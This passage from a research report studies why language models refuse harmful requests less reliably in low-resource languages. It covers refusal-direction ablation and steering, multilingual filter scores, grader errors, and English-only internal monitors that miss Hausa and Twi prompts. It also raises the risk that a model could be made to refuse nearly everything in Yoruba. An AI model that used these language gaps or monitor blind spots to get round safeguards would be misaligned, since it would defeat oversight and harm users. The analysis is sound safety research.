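Gemma's compliance rises at every step as separation falls, which fits the explanation. The other two models' scores don't fit it. In both, Yoruba has the second-clearest separation but by far the highest compliance. Llama also separates German least clearly but complies with only 3.5% of the German prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the separation score even when the groups lie close together. If so, the score is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse.

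### Where the transfer weakens

Ivanova repeated the experiment in her added languages. Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in Bashkir and Tajik, but harmful prompts alone seldom make it do so. Harmful and harmless prompts were also much less separated in Bashkir (0.046) and Tajik (0.065) than in English (0.356). We would expect both results if languages share a refusal mechanism and the model processes some languages too poorly to trigger it.

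Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts were much weaker. Ivanova compared their effects with a measure that allows for high compliance at the start:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{post}} - c_{\text{base}}}{1 - c_{\text{base}}}$$

$c_{\text{base}}$ is the compliance rate before the researcher suppresses a direction and $c_{\text{post}}$ is the rate afterwards, so $\Delta$ is the share of the original refusals that disappears. She concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't work reliably in any language, but her figures are more mixed. Suppressing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 72%, a $\Delta$ of about 0.63.

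We should also expect a refusal direction computed from these languages to be weak, whatever the mechanism. If a model treats harmful and harmless Tajik prompts almost alike, the difference between their average activations will contain little information about refusal. A weak direction therefore doesn't show that Tajik has its own refusal mechanism.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found less sharing still. They took harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and measured how much of the English refusal direction appeared in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

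$$\text{Retained}_\ell = 100 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

$r_{\text{en}}$ is the step from harmless to harmful prompts in English, and $r_\ell$ is the same step in language $\ell$. The value reported is the component of $r_\ell$ along $r_{\text{en}}$, as a percentage of the length of $r_{\text{en}}$. A low value can mean that $r_\ell$ is short or that it points in a different direction from $r_{\text{en}}$. At layer 16, the value was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model that the paper tabulates, and negative in several. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, where the cosine between the two steps was 0.46 and the Swahili step was about 59% as long as the English one.

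These results count against a complete English pivot in these languages. If the models had converted Hausa questions into English equivalents, the English refusal signal should have appeared too. It is less clear what goes wrong instead. Oppong and colleagues examined hidden states rather than answers, so their results don't show how often the models would have refused. They also measured the signal in every language only at the prompt's last token, and the signal for Hausa might be stronger elsewhere.

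Oppong and colleagues compared literal translations of harmful prompts with versions that native speakers had rewritten to suit local ways of speaking. The steps from harmless prompts to each of the two versions were almost identical, with cosines from 0.95 to 0.996. They take this as a sign that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't pass them on to the safety mechanism. However, both steps start from the same harmless prompts, so any general difference between the harmless and harmful sets, such as topic or length, would make the steps alike even if the model had not represented either version as harmful.

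### How a model learns to refuse

Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how either recognition or refusal could occur without the other. In one example, a user asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude refuses because mixing the two produces a toxic gas, although it will advertise either one alone. It has to know this fact before it can recognise the harm.

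Lindsey and colleagues traced this and other refusals, and propose that a model learns about many kinds of harm from ordinary text. In their account, safety training then connects the features for these harms to more general features for harmful requests, which lead to a refusal. As evidence, they report that replacement networks trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. They also found that features for particular dangers feed into the general ones.

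If the features for particular dangers are active in every language, developers need to connect them to refusal only once. That connection won't help if a Hausa prompt fails to activate the features. A model could also learn some dangers only from text in one language. The examples of refusal are in English, so they don't show which of these happens in practice. The features also fell into several loose groups, which suggests that a single refusal direction is a simplification.

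### Whether safety training carries over

Experiments that change the language of safety training test the hypotheses more directly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that training a model to refuse in English did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. The training transferred better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish.

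If the model kept languages strictly separate, there would be no transfer between them, so this result counts against strict separation. If all languages fully shared one space, relatedness would not matter once the model understood both languages. But a model can use what it knows of Polish to read Czech, so relatedness may matter mainly for understanding. Belarusian may also benefit from its similarity to Russian. Tajik is harder to explain, because Tajik and Persian speakers can largely understand each other. Tajik is written in Cyrillic, which may prevent the model from using what it learned from Persian. Running the same prompts in Persian would show how much the script matters.

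Most of the studies in a systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), attribute differences in safety between languages to the uneven mix of languages in pretraining. The review describes work in which safety training mainly helped languages that were already well represented in the pretraining data. This fits a shared mechanism that needs good input. Uneven pretraining data doesn't explain the Japanese and Korean figures above, since both languages have plenty of text but had the highest compliance rates after Yoruba in all three models.

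### Other explanations for the gap

The Japanese and Korean results may be due to a lack of safety examples in those languages. A model that reads Japanese well but has seen few refusals in Japanese would be more likely to comply, as the language-tied hypothesis predicts. The pattern could also come partly from the test, because a classifier might label a polite evasion as compliance after it is translated into English. Vij and colleagues' annotators found that models avoid blunt refusals in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, where they would be impolite. However, French had low compliance rates in two of Wang and colleagues' three models, so politeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

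Translation errors in the prompts can also distort results. If a translation loses the harmful part of a request, the model has nothing to refuse. Avoiding such errors takes a lot of work. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes XSafety, a test with 2,800 questions in each of ten languages. Professional proofreaders corrected its machine translations in two rounds, and more than 99% of a random 10% sample then passed inspection.

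Even a perfectly translated prompt can test for the wrong harm, because an answer that would break the law in one country could be harmless in another. One prompt in the Cantonese test concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which had already expired in Canada, where the annotators worked. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that developers may need to adapt tests to local norms and not just translate them. Harms that people discuss mainly in one country may also be missing from English safety data. If a model was never trained to refuse such requests, a shared space has no refusal to transfer to other languages.

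### Filters and graders

A filter's accuracy can be misleading when most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a filter flags 20 of those along with two harmless ones. It is right 91.8% of the time, and 91% of its alarms are correct, which is its precision. But it catches only 20% of the harmful requests, which is its recall. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

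*SingGuard* (2026) found that several existing filters flagged too few harmful prompts in languages other than English, so they had high precision and accuracy but very low recall (the share of harmful prompts caught). *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark of 11 filters, compares false-alarm rates only among filters that catch at least half of the harmful text, because a filter that flags nothing never raises a false alarm.

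*OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives F1 scores, here out of 100, for toxic prompts in many languages:

| Filter | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | Japanese | Average over all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 53.1 | 43.9 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 95.4 | 77.4 | 21.1 | 34.9 | 53.4 | 42.7 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 49.2 | 46.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 90.2 | 80.9 |
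| Qwen3Guard-4B (strict) | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 91.3 | 85.0 |

NemoGuard has the best English score in the table but the lowest average. LlamaGuard3 scores almost equally across languages but poorly in all of them, so a small gap between languages does not guarantee good protection. WildGuard is weak in Arabic and Japanese, which is a good reason to translate answers into English before grading them with it, as Wang and colleagues did, although translation adds its own errors.

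Scores depend on the setup. On the same collection of prompts, *SingGuard* reports an F1 of 0.55 for WildGuard, compared with the average of 0.44 here. In *SEALGuard* (2025), OpenAI's commercial moderation tool caught 59.7% of unsafe prompts in English but only 29.4% in nine Southeast Asian languages.

Grading models have similar problems. In the governments' test, the grading model disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. The most common reason was that an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The grader often rated these answers safe, which makes a model look safer than it is. A grader can also mistake a polite refusal for compliance, which makes a model look less safe than it is, so correcting every score by the same amount wouldn't help.

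Needless refusal has received less attention in low-resource languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* notes that MORBench, a multilingual test of harmless requests that look risky, does not cover these languages. Without such a test, a developer could close the gap in harmful compliance by making a model refuse almost everything in a language such as Yoruba.

### Consequences for oversight

A good safety result in English is little evidence of safety in an untested language. This also applies to tools that inspect a model's internal states. Oppong and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish safe from unsafe English prompts using the model's hidden states. The classifiers were very accurate in English but often gave unsafe Hausa and Twi prompts a low probability of being unsafe. An internal monitor tested only in English could miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse.

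When a model reasons in English about a Hindi request, a monitor built for English can read the reasoning, but many Hindi speakers can't. If the developer makes the model reason in Hindi instead, the monitor needs testing in Hindi.

Weaknesses in the model and its filter also multiply. Suppose that in English a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and a filter catches 60% of the rest, so that 2% get through. If the figures in another language are 70% and 30%, then 21% get through. The model fails six times as often as in English, but the whole system fails more than ten times as often. This assumes that the model and the filter fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same requests, even more will get through.

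Governments' joint tests are one check on developers' claims, but they are infrequent. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, extends them to agents, with sections on leaks of sensitive information and fraud in eight languages besides English. That exercise took place in July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no published joint exercise after it. Vij and colleagues ran most of their tests only once and had few annotators for most languages, so small differences between languages in their results may be due to chance.

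### Remedies and what they cost

Training filters on more languages has had clear effects. *IndicGuard* (2026) covers English and ten Indian languages, and its F1 score for English is only 0.012 above the average of the others on prompts and 0.010 on answers. Developers may not need examples in every language. *CREST* (2025) reports that a filter trained on a selection of languages had similar results in low-resource languages outside that selection. This is some evidence that a system can learn to recognise harm in a way that carries over to other languages, although a filter has a simpler task than a model that must also write an answer.

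Local harms are harder to cover. *LionGuard 2* (2025) compared seven moderation systems on detailed categories of harm, using mainly local test sets, and scores ranged from 30% to 70%. Its own filter generally did as well as the others or better, so building a filter for local use helps, but the filter still makes many errors.

Another option is to train the model itself in more languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* generates safety examples for 60 languages from templates and checks that the harmful intent survives translation. The method in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* doesn't need model answers in each language, which removes one of the more expensive steps, but developers still have to write or translate the questions.

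Adding the English refusal direction roughly halved compliance with harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, but compliance remained above 40%. This method requires access to the model's internal states, and it would probably make the model refuse harmless requests more often.

Translating requests into English first is simpler. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* found that translation and extra processing in English helped smaller models and low-resource languages, but did little for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) warns that translation can change or lose the part of a request that makes it dangerous, most likely in the languages that translation systems handle worst. Users also want answers in their own language, but the refusal study found that strictly requiring a reply in that language can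 make smaller models less safe, so developers of those models may have to choose between answers the user can read and more reliable refusals.
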